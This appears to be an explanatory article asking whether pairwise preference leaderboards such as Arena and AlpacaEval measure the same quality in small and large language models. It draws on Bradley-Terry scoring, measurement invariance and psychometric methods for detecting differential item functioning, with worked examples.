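# Do pairwise preference evaluations measure the same thing in small and large language models?

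## How head-to-head comparisons turn into model scores

In a pairwise preference evaluation, two large language models answer the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer. The model that wins more often ranks higher.

Suppose a small model and a large model each face the same opponent on a thousand prompts, and each wins 600 times. A leaderboard would score them equally, even if the small model won mostly because its answers had short paragraphs, clear headings and a friendly tone, while the large one won because its answers were correct. The same score would then reflect different qualities in the two models. Nobody appears to have published a full test of whether this happens across model sizes, though plenty of research is relevant to the question.

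A *candidate* is a model whose answers the judge evaluates. A *baseline* is a fixed model that every candidate is compared with. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons a candidate wins against a baseline or a pool of other models.

### From prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints one comparison in full, between LLaMA-13B, which had learned only to continue text, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. The first question was a multiple-choice question about what happens if the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, and both models answered that the money supply increases. The follow-up asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA produced three fragments that mostly repeated one another, while Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates,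 inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer, calling it accurate and "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

Few people would dispute the verdict, but Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates contains an error. It claims that mortgages and car loans may become more expensive when the Fed drives up demand for bonds, but higher demand for bonds pushes interest rates down. GPT-4, the judge, missed this. Catching it would probably not have changed the verdict, since Vicuna's answer was still much better than the other one. The tally records one win for Vicuna and omits the judge's reasons.

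The order of the answers matters too. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. In Zheng and colleagues' strict version, an answer has to win both times, or the comparison counts as a tie.

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is the win rate. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) defines it as the probability that one model beats another on a random prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Judges are asked to compare answers rather than mark each one out of 100 because they seem to be better at comparing. In a sample of 480 answers that Sood reanalysed, a model judge had given 61% of them exactly the same score. The drawback of comparing is that a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

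### The main leaderboards

The best-known source of human votes is Arena, which started as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was known as LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Two years later, Arena put the total above five million.

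Arena now computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the next part explains, plus an adjustment for style. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to appear on the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns, so Arena added a correction for each bias. Since July 2026, Arena has given new models provisional scores from a reward model, a program that has learned from past votes to predict how people will vote. It replaces these with scores based on human votes once it has enough of them.

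AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge instead of the public. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each candidate model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same fixed set of 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the candidate's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores exactly 50%.

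MT-Bench is smaller and a little older, with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. A model judge either compares two answers or grades one answer at a time, so an MT-Bench score is not always a win rate. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

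Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena's users but gives every model the same set, as the fixed test sets do. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, had GPT-4 Turbo score 200,000 user prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. A judge model compares each candidate's answers with those of one baseline, an early GPT-4. It first works out its own solution, then rates each pair of answers on a five-point scale, so a heavy loss lowers a candidate's score more than a narrow one. It sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per candidate. The current version, 2.0, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*. Those judges date from 2025 and are well behind today's best models.

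### The Bradley-Terry model

A plain win rate is enough if every candidate faces the same baseline on the same prompts. But on Arena, some pairs of models meet far more often than others. In the early votes that Chiang and colleagues tabulated, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Gemini Pro met the smallest Llama 2 model in 30. A model that mostly faced weak opponents would have an inflated win rate.

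The Bradley-Terry model gets round this by giving each model a single number, its strength, written θ (theta). The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The logarithm of the odds that model i beats model j equals the difference in their strengths, θᵢ − θⱼ. If the strengths are equal, each model wins half the time. With a gap of 0.4, the stronger model wins about 60% of the time, and with a gap of 0.8, about 69%. A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's estimated strength more than beating a weak one.

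Readers may know these scores as Elo ratings, after the system used in chess. Elo uses the same curve with different units. One unit of strength is about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.4 is about 70 points. Arena originally updated its ratings after every comparison, as chess ratings are after every game, then switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. It still reports the results in Elo-like units. In a sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1,061. That 63-point gap corresponds to Pro beating Flash about 59% of the time.

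Only the gap between two models' scores has meaning, because adding 500 points to every model leaves all the predicted win rates the same. Whoever fits the scores therefore has to pick a zero. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, while *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) sets the average strength to zero. The plain formula doesn't account for ties, so Chiang and colleagues counted each one as half a win and half a loss.

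The formula makes the strong assumption that one number per model is enough. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, whose names give their parameters in billions, allow a rough check. In Chiang and colleagues' table, the 70B model beat the 13B in 61% of 383 battles, and the 13B beat the 7B in 53% of 251. Those results correspond to strength gaps of about 0.45 and 0.12, so the formula predicts from their sum that the 70B should beat the 7B about 64% of the time. It won 58% of 134 battles, but with so few votes, chance could easily explain the difference. It is less certain that one number is enough across a much wider range of sizes.

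In the earlier example, the small and the large model each beat the same opponent 60% of the time. Both get a strength 0.4 above that opponent's, regardless of how they won, and the formula predicts an even split between them.

### What a score is supposed to measure

Psychologists call the unobserved quality behind a score a *construct*. A pupil's mathematical ability is a construct, which a teacher infers from test marks. The test has *reliability* if a pupil who retook it a week later, having learned nothing in between, would get about the same mark. It has *construct validity* if the marks reflect mathematical ability. A test that puts every sum inside a long paragraph may produce very stable marks, but it is largely a reading test for pupils who struggle with the paragraphs, even though it is still a mathematics test for those who read fluently. *Measurement invariance* means that a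 test has no such difference between groups.

Leaderboards offer good evidence of reliability. For 20 leading models, Li and colleagues calculated the share of pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap on each benchmark. The share was 87.4% on Arena-Hard and only 22.6% on MT-Bench. Arena prints a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, the range of places the model could plausibly hold given the uncertainty in the votes. More votes will narrow this range, but votes cast for tidy answers still won't measure accuracy.

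Validity is harder to establish, partly because the usual evidence for a model judge is that it agrees with human voters. That agreement is useful evidence if the goal is to measure human preference. If the goal is to measure correctness, the voters' own judgment needs checking first. Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that votes may not reflect factual accuracy, since checking claims by hand is slow. Measuring "alignment" raises a similar problem. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) argues that a score based on pairwise preferences can measure alignment only relative to a chosen set of preferences. Comparisons of mathematical reasoning and comparisons of safety set different targets, even if both produce a percentage with the same name.

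Judges may respond to both the style and the substance of an answer. *Style* covers features such as length, formatting and tone, which a writer can change while making the same claims. *Substance* is what the answer claims, advises or does, including whether it is correct and safe. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, drew this distinction by measuring four style features: answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items.

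It is not always clear whether a model wins because of its ability or the length of its answers. Dubois and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare GPT-4 Turbo with itself, changing only the instruction about how much to write. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Its abilities were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference. But longer answers may also contain more useful information, so some of those wins may have been deserved.

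### Model size is not ability

A model's size can mean its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) or its training compute (the total calculation used to train it). Developers who release their models openly often put the parameter count in the name. Arena's changelog lists granite-4.2-3b, with 3 billion parameters, and qwen3.5-122b-a10b, which has 122 billion but uses only about 10 billion of them at each step. Any study of size has to choose which of those two counts to use for such a model, and the choice depends on the question.

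Companies usually treat the size of their leading closed models as a trade secret, and a model's name may not indicate it. In the same changelog's entry for gpt-6-astra-max, "max" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size in 2023. Anyone comparing votes by model size must therefore work mostly with open models or guess.

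Even when a model's size is public, it is a poor guide to ability across generations. The bigger models won in the Llama 2 results above, as expected within a family whose members had similar training, but that advantage disappears against newer models. Mixtral-8x7B, which has fewer parameters than Llama-2-70B and came out several months later, won 58% of their 862 battles on Arena. In Li and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B ranks above Llama-2-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. A smaller model can also score higher without being newer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* results have OpenAI's o1-mini slightly ahead of o1-preview, 0.79 to 0.78, although the two came out on the same day and o1-mini was smaller and cheaper.

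The two definitions of size, parameter count and training compute, can also give different results. Llama-3-8B has far fewer parameters than Llama-2-70B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2 trillion for the larger model. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by tokens to estimate compute, and by that rule the two models needed roughly the same amount.

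## What it means to measure the same construct in two groups

After choosing a definition of size, a researcher sorts the models into *size bands*, groups of similar size. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, uses four: under 1.7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 billion, 15 to 32 billion, and 70 billion or more. The large models in such a study will probably score higher on average, and this may be because they are better. The measure is biased only if equally good small and large models would get different scores on average.

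Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, illustrate the distinction with an imaginary height questionnaire. One item asks people whether they have trouble reaching the top shelves in a library. More women than men will say yes, since women are shorter on average, but a man and a woman of the same height should give the same answer. Another item asks whether they would do well on a basketball team. A fairly tall woman may picture a women's team and say yes, while a man of her height pictures a men's team and says no. The gap on the shelf item reflects a real difference between the groups in the construct, which psychologists call *impact*. The basketball item has *differential item functioning*, or DIF, which the next part covers.

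Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the general condition and credits it to a 1989 paper by Mellenbergh. Write x for a score, η (eta) for the construct and g for the group. A measure is invariant if

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

for every score, every level of the construct and every group. F is the distribution of scores, and the vertical bar means "given". So once someone knows how good a model is, learning its size band should not change what score they expect it to get. The condition covers the spread of scores as well as the average. If scores are noisier in one group, Meredith notes, applicants with the same qualifications have different chances of selection depending on their group.

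The equation has no meaning until researchers specify whether the construct η is preference or correctness and which variable g defines the groups. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once researchers also split each sex by age. Similarly, a result for bands of parameter count would not show whether the evaluation is invariant across bands of training compute.

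Without invariance, a difference in average scores could come from a difference in the construct or from a difference in how the construct relates to the scores, as Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They mainly criticize giving language models intelligence tests and personality questionnaires designed for people, but they extend the argument to comparisons among models. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry. A developer who trained a model on legal questions could raise its overall score without making it more intelligent in general, so the same MMLU score might mean different things for two models with different training.

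### Four levels of invariance

Nobody can observe η, so researchers usually test invariance through a factor model, which treats several scores as signs of one hidden quality:

x = τ + λη + ε

For MT-Bench, a researcher might assume that each model has a separate strength in each of the eight categories, and that these strengths all depend on one underlying quality. A model's score in a category is then τ + λ × quality + ε. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected score of a model whose quality is zero. The *loading*, λ (lambda), is how much the score rises per unit of quality, and ε (epsilon) covers everything else, including chance. The researcher fits this equation to both size bands, requires more of its parts to be equal across the bands at each step, and checks whether the fit gets much worse.

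| Level | What must match across size bands | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores depend on which quality | A claim that both bands share the same broad structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | Comparing a gap between two small models with a gap between two large ones |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | Comparing the bands' average quality, or a small model with a large one |
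| Strict | Also the variance of ε | Applying one cut-off to both bands fairly |

Configural invariance would fail if one quality, such as staying on topic, drove all eight scores among small models, while the large models' scores depended on two qualities, technical accuracy and writing skill. Personality tests show a similar difference between people and language models. People's answers to the standard questionnaires fall into five traits, known as the Big Five, but a 2025 factor analysis by Wang and colleagues, cited in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), did not find those five traits in language models' answers.

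In a metric failure, one unit of quality might add 1.0 to a small model's coding strength but only 0.5 to a large model's. A coding gap of 0.5 would then represent half a unit of quality among small models and a whole unit among large ones. Sühr and colleagues measured a difference of this kind with a questionnaire item about being inventive. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6%. Sühr and colleagues treated repeated runs of one model as if they were a population of people, which they admit is open to dispute.

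Scalar invariance fails if large models get a bonus that their quality doesn't explain. Suppose their writing strengths are 0.4 higher than those of equally good small models, perhaps because of smoother formatting. Gaps within each band would be unaffected, but a large model would beat an equally good small one on writing prompts about 60% of the time. A failure of strict invariance is harder to see, because the averages match but one band's scores scatter more widely. If a company shortlists every model that scores above some mark, models whose quality is slightly below it will get through more often if they come from the noisier band.

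Skipping these checks and pooling the groups can also mislead. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he pooled the two groups, he needed a fourth factor to get an adequate fit, and it was "essentially uninterpretable" unless one knew that it represented sex differences. A pooled analysis of small and large models could likewise produce a factor that looks like an impressive quality but only reflects model size.

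### Reliability, agreement and stable rankings

Leaderboards usually defend their scores with other kinds of evidence, and none of it establishes invariance.

Comparing reliability coefficients does not show whether an evaluation measures the same construct in small and large models. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a standard reliability coefficient of 0.52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 marking short science answers against ten-point checklists. A marker who made no mistakes would also have got 0.52 on those answers. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The same judge could therefore look reliable in one size band and unreliable in another because answers in one band vary more in quality. Two bands could also have equal coefficients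 while votes reflect coherence in one and style in the other.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking a judge's consistency under reworded prompts before comparing its ratings with people's. Both checks are sensible, but neither compares one group of candidates with another. The paper also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model isn't fit to judge, but Zhu objects that reliability, too, depends on the spread of the samples.

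If human voters favour polished answers from large models over plainer ones of equal substance, a model judge that agrees with them perfectly will share their bias. High agreement can also hide differences between judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of 1,600 news summaries with ratings from 17 open models. When the comparison included only expert raters and model judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.69. The correlation was only 0.09 for how far each summary's ratings strayed from a statistical model's predictions, which the study used as a sign of how hard the summary was to judge. Across the full set of judges, the models had more trouble than people with factual consistency and less with coherence. The study compared groups of judges, so it provides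 no direct evidence about small and large candidates.

Stable rankings do not show that a test measures the same construct in two groups. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models dilemmas about cultural values, varying the topic and the model's role, and for some models the language and sampling temperature. The models stayed in much the same order while their absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found something similar with about 100 models and one set of maths problems in 11 languages. Ranking the models on half the problems, chosen by difficulty, gave almost the same order as the full set, with a correlation of about 0.97. But agreement between languages on which problems were hard was only moderate, at 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

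Rankings agree even more easily when the models differ in size. If every large model already leads every small one, a leaderboard could add 50 undeserved points to every large model's score without changing any ranks. And if bigger models do better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank a mix of large and small models similarly. *Gold vs. Translation* therefore treats matching rankings as the weaker test, and also examines whether translated scores predict anything beyond what model size and language proficiency already predict.

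### A judge whose rule never changes

An invented example separates two things that are easy to confuse: a change in how the judge decides, and a change in what the win rates track. Imagine a judge who gives coherence and correctness a weight of 1 each and style a weight of 0.5, for every model of every size. A model's Bradley-Terry strength is then

θ = coherence + correctness + 0.5 × style

Suppose the three qualities vary independently. Small models differ widely in coherence because some of them ramble. Nearly all large models are coherent, but their developers have chosen very different styles. A quality's contribution to the variation in strength is its squared weight times its variance. Style, for example, contributes 0.25 × 1 among small models and 0.25 × 2 among large ones.

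| Quality | Weight | Variance, small models | Share of variation in strength | Variance, large models | Share of variation in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 | 4 | 76% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 19% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Style | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 2 | 45% |

Win rates among the small models mostly reflect coherence. Among the large models, win rates from the same judge reflect correctness and style equally. Coherence hardly counts there because the large models barely differ in it, an effect known as range restriction. Correctness also matters more among the large models than among the small ones, so a larger role for style doesn't have to make correctness matter less.

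If one small model is a point stronger than another, the best guess is that it leads by 0.76 in coherence and 0.10 in style. If both models are large, the best guess is that the stronger one leads by 0.09 in coherence and 0.91 in style. A buyer who interprets a one-point lead the same way in both bands will be badly wrong in one of them.

Borsboom and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. They distinguish a trait's absolute level from a person's position relative to their own group, measured in standard deviations. If groups differ in spread, an item that responds equally to the absolute trait in both must respond unequally to relative position. In the example, the judge applies the same rule to both bands, so a model one standard deviation above its band's average in coherence gains 2 points of strength if it is small, but only 0.32 if it is large.

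Whether this violates invariance depends on how the construct is defined. If η is whatever the judge prefers, then η is θ, and invariance holds. It also holds if the construct is all three qualities together, though a single number can't represent all three.

If η is meant to be substance, here coherence plus correctness, style becomes part of the error term. It contributes 0.25 to the error variance in the small band and 0.5 in the large one, so strict invariance fails. Scalar invariance holds only if the two bands have the same average style. If large models average one point higher on style, they gain 0.5 in strength, and a typical large model beats a small one of equal substance about 62% of the time.

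A researcher who assumed a single quality and fitted it separately in each band would probably also find bias. Meredith warns that such an analysis picks up the dominant factor in each group, and here the dominant factors differ.

Invariance means that models of equal quality have the same expected scores whichever group they belong to. But people use a leaderboard to infer quality from scores, and that inference also depends on how much the models in each group vary. Meredith makes a related point about pay, that the regression of salary on qualifications can differ between groups even under strict invariance. So even a successful invariance test would not show that a lead among small models means the same as a lead among large ones. Win rates could also track different qualities in the two groups even if judges treated both groups the same way. Real judges may not do so, since the weight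 they give each quality could shift as answers become harder to check.

### Can a hidden size affect the votes?

Someone could argue that Arena's anonymous voting guarantees invariance, because invariance fails only if size influences the votes between equally good models, and a judge who can't see a model's size can't be influenced by it.

A model's size can influence voters through its answers, even if they don't know how large it is. If larger models tend to produce neater formatting, and voters like neat formatting, larger models will gain votes for it. Similarly, a wordy maths test is harder for pupils who read poorly, even if a computer marks it without knowing who they are. Meredith attributes item bias to this kind of cause, where the groups differ on a factor that the analysis has ignored.

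The argument establishes only that a blind judge's vote is independent of model size given the full text of both answers. Invariance requires the vote to be independent of model size given the quality of the answers, which is a stronger condition because two answers of equal quality can be very different texts.

Hiding the names stops voters from rewarding a model's reputation, although a judge might still recognise a model's writing style. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated from MT-Bench data that GPT-4 favoured models from its own company by 0.41 in log-odds, enough for such a model to win 60% of contests against an equally good rival. They call this a direct violation of measurement invariance. The estimate is doubtful. By their description, the pairwise verdicts came from GPT-4, and with only one judge, favouritism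 toward OpenAI's models can't be distinguished from those models being better. Their correction also raised the affiliated models' ratings, although removing an unfair advantage should lower them. In any case, they grouped models by company, so the result does not show a bias by size.

### Is the standard too strict?

Wu, Li and Zumbo call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs between groups, but real tests seldom achieve it. If both claims are true, few such comparisons are justified. Since these comparisons are often useful, a critic may conclude that the requirement is unreasonable.

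Different comparisons need different levels of invariance. Comparing only gaps within bands, for example, does not require equal intercepts. Meredith describes invariance as an idealization that nobody can finally establish. He thinks scientists can learn from weaker forms if a theory explains the differences, but he holds practical users of tests, such as employers choosing between applicants, to the strict standard.

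A compromise called *partial invariance* requires only some items to behave the same way in both groups. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, and they accept either full or partial invariance as a basis for a common scale. In the MT-Bench example, suppose the unearned bonus of 0.4 for large models affects only writing, one of the eight categories. A researcher could give writing a separate intercept in each band and compare the bands using the other seven. Even a plain average of all eight would be off by only 0.05, which barely changes the expected win rate. However, it is hard to know which categories are free of the bonus. If all eight share the same bonus, the votes alone can't distinguish it from higher quality.

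Researchers who compare values across countries have a fiercer version of this dispute, which Didenko and colleagues summarise. In a 2021 paper that calls non-invariance an overstated problem, Welzel and colleagues argue that good measures can fail the tests. If nearly everyone in a country answers near one end of a scale, their answers can't vary much, so the items correlate weakly and the loadings look wrong. Welzel and colleagues would rather check whether scores predict the outside facts they should predict. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable.

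Both points apply to language models. Strong new models may beat an old baseline almost every time, so their win rates bunch near 100% and correlate weakly with one another. That ceiling alone could make a metric test fail. On outside checks, Meuleman's reply is weaker when the question is whether a model's answers are correct, because a sum is right or wrong whatever the size of the model that did it. The reply still applies fully to qualities such as good advice, where the outside measure is usually another judge's opinion.

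### Do language models form a population?

Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr and colleagues doubt that language models have an equivalent. Researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible answers. About 4,500 models appeared on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, but many derive from a few originals, and new models arrive so quickly that any sample soon goes out of date. If latent-variable methods need a population and language models don't form one, the methods don't seem to apply.

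This objection limits the conclusions more than it rules out the method. Meredith found the idea of a parent population "slippery at best" even for people, and noted how many samples in his field were chosen for convenience. A researcher can still test whether a measure is invariant across 40 named models and report the result as a fact about those 40. But they can't easily generalise to small models as a whole, or treat twenty fine-tuned versions of one Llama model as twenty independent cases.

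Some checks partly address this problem. *Gold vs. Translation* repeats its analysis with one model family left out each time, to see whether any single family is responsible for the result. Dhar and colleagues split their models in half and got similar estimates for the test items from each half. All of their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, though, so that stability may not extend to larger ones.

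The shortage of models is harder to fix. The bands in *Gold vs. Translation* contain seven or eight language models each. A factor model of the eight MT-Bench categories would have to estimate eight intercepts, eight loadings and eight error variances in every band, and seven or eight language models are far too few to do that well. Collecting more votes per model would make each score more precise but would not increase the number of models.

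However, language models allow experiments that can't be done with people. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change one condition and run the same model again from a fresh start. The AlpacaEval experiment did this by asking models for concise and detailed answers. Repeating it with models from several size bands would show whether the same change in style adds the same number of votes in each band. The models would not need to be a random sample.

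## Differential item functioning and how it is detected

Partial invariance helps only if researchers can identify which items work the same way in both groups, so psychologists check items one at a time. An item has *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if members of two groups who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of succeeding on that item. With language models, the item could be a benchmark question and the groups could be small and large models.

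### DIF, impact and bias

A gap in raw results may only be impact, meaning a real difference in ability between groups, as Wells points out in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*. The gap on the library-shelf question is an example. Researchers therefore have to match test-takers on ability before comparing their results. The testing company ETS calls this "the need to compare the comparable" in *DIF Detection and Description*.

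Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, a course text, analyses a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 8, 55% of the males and 47% of the females answered correctly. But the males also did slightly better on the whole test, and among students with similar total scores the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. On question 12, the females led by only three percentage points, but Briggs found moderate DIF in their favour because, given their total scores, they should have been slightly behind.

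DIF doesn't show that a question is unfair either. For example, large models might do better on a question about Welsh grammar than small models of equal overall ability, because they remember more of the rare text in their training data. The question would then have DIF. It would still belong in a benchmark meant to measure knowledge of many languages, but it would give large models an unfair advantage in one meant to measure logical reasoning. The statistics are the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the question and decide whether it is fair. Briggs adds that a test can be unfair even if none of its items has DIF, for example because one group never had the chance to learn the material.

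### Item response curves

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and the properties of items together. One common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry, with the item's difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

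A graph of this probability against ability is an *item response curve*. Without DIF, one curve fits both groups. In *uniform DIF*, the groups have different difficulties but the same discrimination, so one curve sits to the right of the other. In *non-uniform DIF*, the discriminations differ and the curves cross. The probabilities below come from two pairs of curves that Briggs plots. In the uniform case, a is 1.2 for both groups, and b is 0 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2. In the non-uniform case, b is 0 for both groups, and a is 1.5 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2.

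| Ability | Uniform DIF, group 1 | Uniform DIF, group 2 | Non-uniform DIF, group 1 | Non-uniform DIF, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23% | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 56% | 82% | 65% |

With uniform DIF, group 1 is ahead by 0.96 in log-odds at every ability level. If the DIF is non-uniform, group 2 does better among weak test-takers and worse among strong ones. These differences can cancel when averaged over everyone, so a researcher who looks only at the average may conclude that the item is fine.

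### The Mantel-Haenszel method

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is the most widely used method that doesn't rely on item response theory. It sorts test-takers into strata of similar ability, compares the two groups within each stratum, and pools the comparisons.

Suppose 100 small and 100 large models each answer the same prompt, and a judge compares every answer with one from a fixed baseline. A researcher uses the models' scores on a separate accuracy test as the *matching variable*, the measure of which models count as equally able. These scores divide the models into a lower and a higher stratum, each with 50 small and 50 large models.

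| Stratum | Small models: wins | Small models: losses | Large models: wins | Large models: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Higher accuracy | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

In the lower stratum, a small model's odds of winning are 30 to 20, or 1.5, and a large model's are 20 to 30, or 0.67. Dividing the small model's odds by the large model's gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The same calculation gives 2.67 in the higher stratum.

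To pool them, the researcher takes each stratum in turn, multiplies the small models' wins by the large models' losses, and divides by the number of models in the stratum. Adding up the results gives the top of a fraction. The bottom uses the small models' losses and the large models' wins instead:

(30 × 30/100 + 40 × 20/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 10 × 30/100) = (9 + 8) / (4 + 3) = 17/7 ≈ 2.43

A small model's odds of beating the baseline on this prompt are about 2.4 times those of an equally accurate large model. Without DIF, the ratio would be close to 1.

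ETS, which has developed fairness checks of this kind over several decades, as Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*, recounts, converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(2.43) ≈ −2.1

A negative delta means the item is harder for the *focal group*, the one that might be at a disadvantage, which here is the large models. By size alone, DIF is negligible if the absolute value of delta is below 1 (class A), moderate from 1 to 1.5 (class B) and large above 1.5 (class C), so a delta of −2.1 indicates large DIF.

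The full ETS rule also takes chance into account. According to the *DIF* page of the Winsteps statistics software documentation, an item belongs in class C only if its DIF exceeds 0.43 in log-odds by about two standard errors. The prompt's DIF is 0.89 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.30. It would need a DIF of about 1.03 to be in class C, so it is in class B despite its large DIF. With twice as many models and the same win rates, it would be in class C.

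Raw totals would have given much the same answer in this example because both groups are spread evenly across the strata, which is probably not true of real size bands. Suppose 90 of the 100 small models were in the lower stratum and 90 of the 100 large models in the higher one, with the same win rates within each stratum as before. The small models would win 62 times out of 100 and the large ones 58 times, which looks like a near tie even though small models are 20 points ahead at each level of accuracy. The Mantel-Haenszel calculation still gives 17/7.

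Briggs found 28 questions in class A, three in class B and none in class C on the students' mathematics test. Five of the class A questions had statistically significant DIF that was too small to matter much. The method loses information by sorting scores into strata, and it often misses non-uniform DIF because opposite effects at low and high ability can cancel.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids the strata by treating ability as a continuous number:

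log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

A researcher fits the equation three times, first with ability alone, then adding the group term, then adding the product of ability and group. If the group term improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the item has uniform DIF, and β₂ is its size in log-odds. If the product improves the fit further, the effect of group membership changes with ability, so the DIF is non-uniform.

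Briggs tried this on question 20 of the mathematics test, which 28% of the males and 16% of the females got right. Adding gender improved the fit far more than chance would (p ≈ 0.00002), but adding the product made almost no difference (p = 0.96). So females were less likely to get the question right than males with the same total score, and their disadvantage in log-odds was about the same for weak and strong students.

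### Comparing item parameters

With item response theory, a researcher can estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination in both groups and compare them. But fitting the groups separately can make items appear to differ between groups when they don't, because ability has no natural zero and software usually sets each group's average to zero.

Suppose the stronger group is half a unit better on average and the items have no DIF. An item with a difficulty of 1.0 on the weaker group's scale will have a difficulty of 0.5 on the stronger group's. Every other item will shift by the same amount, so the whole test will appear harder for the weaker group.

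*Anchors*, which are items that the researcher assumes or has already shown to be free of DIF, solve this problem. The researcher shifts one group's scale until the anchors have the same difficulty in both groups, then examines the other items. To test an item, the researcher can fit the model with the item's difficulty and discrimination forced to be equal across groups, fit it again with both free to differ, and check whether the extra freedom improves the fit.

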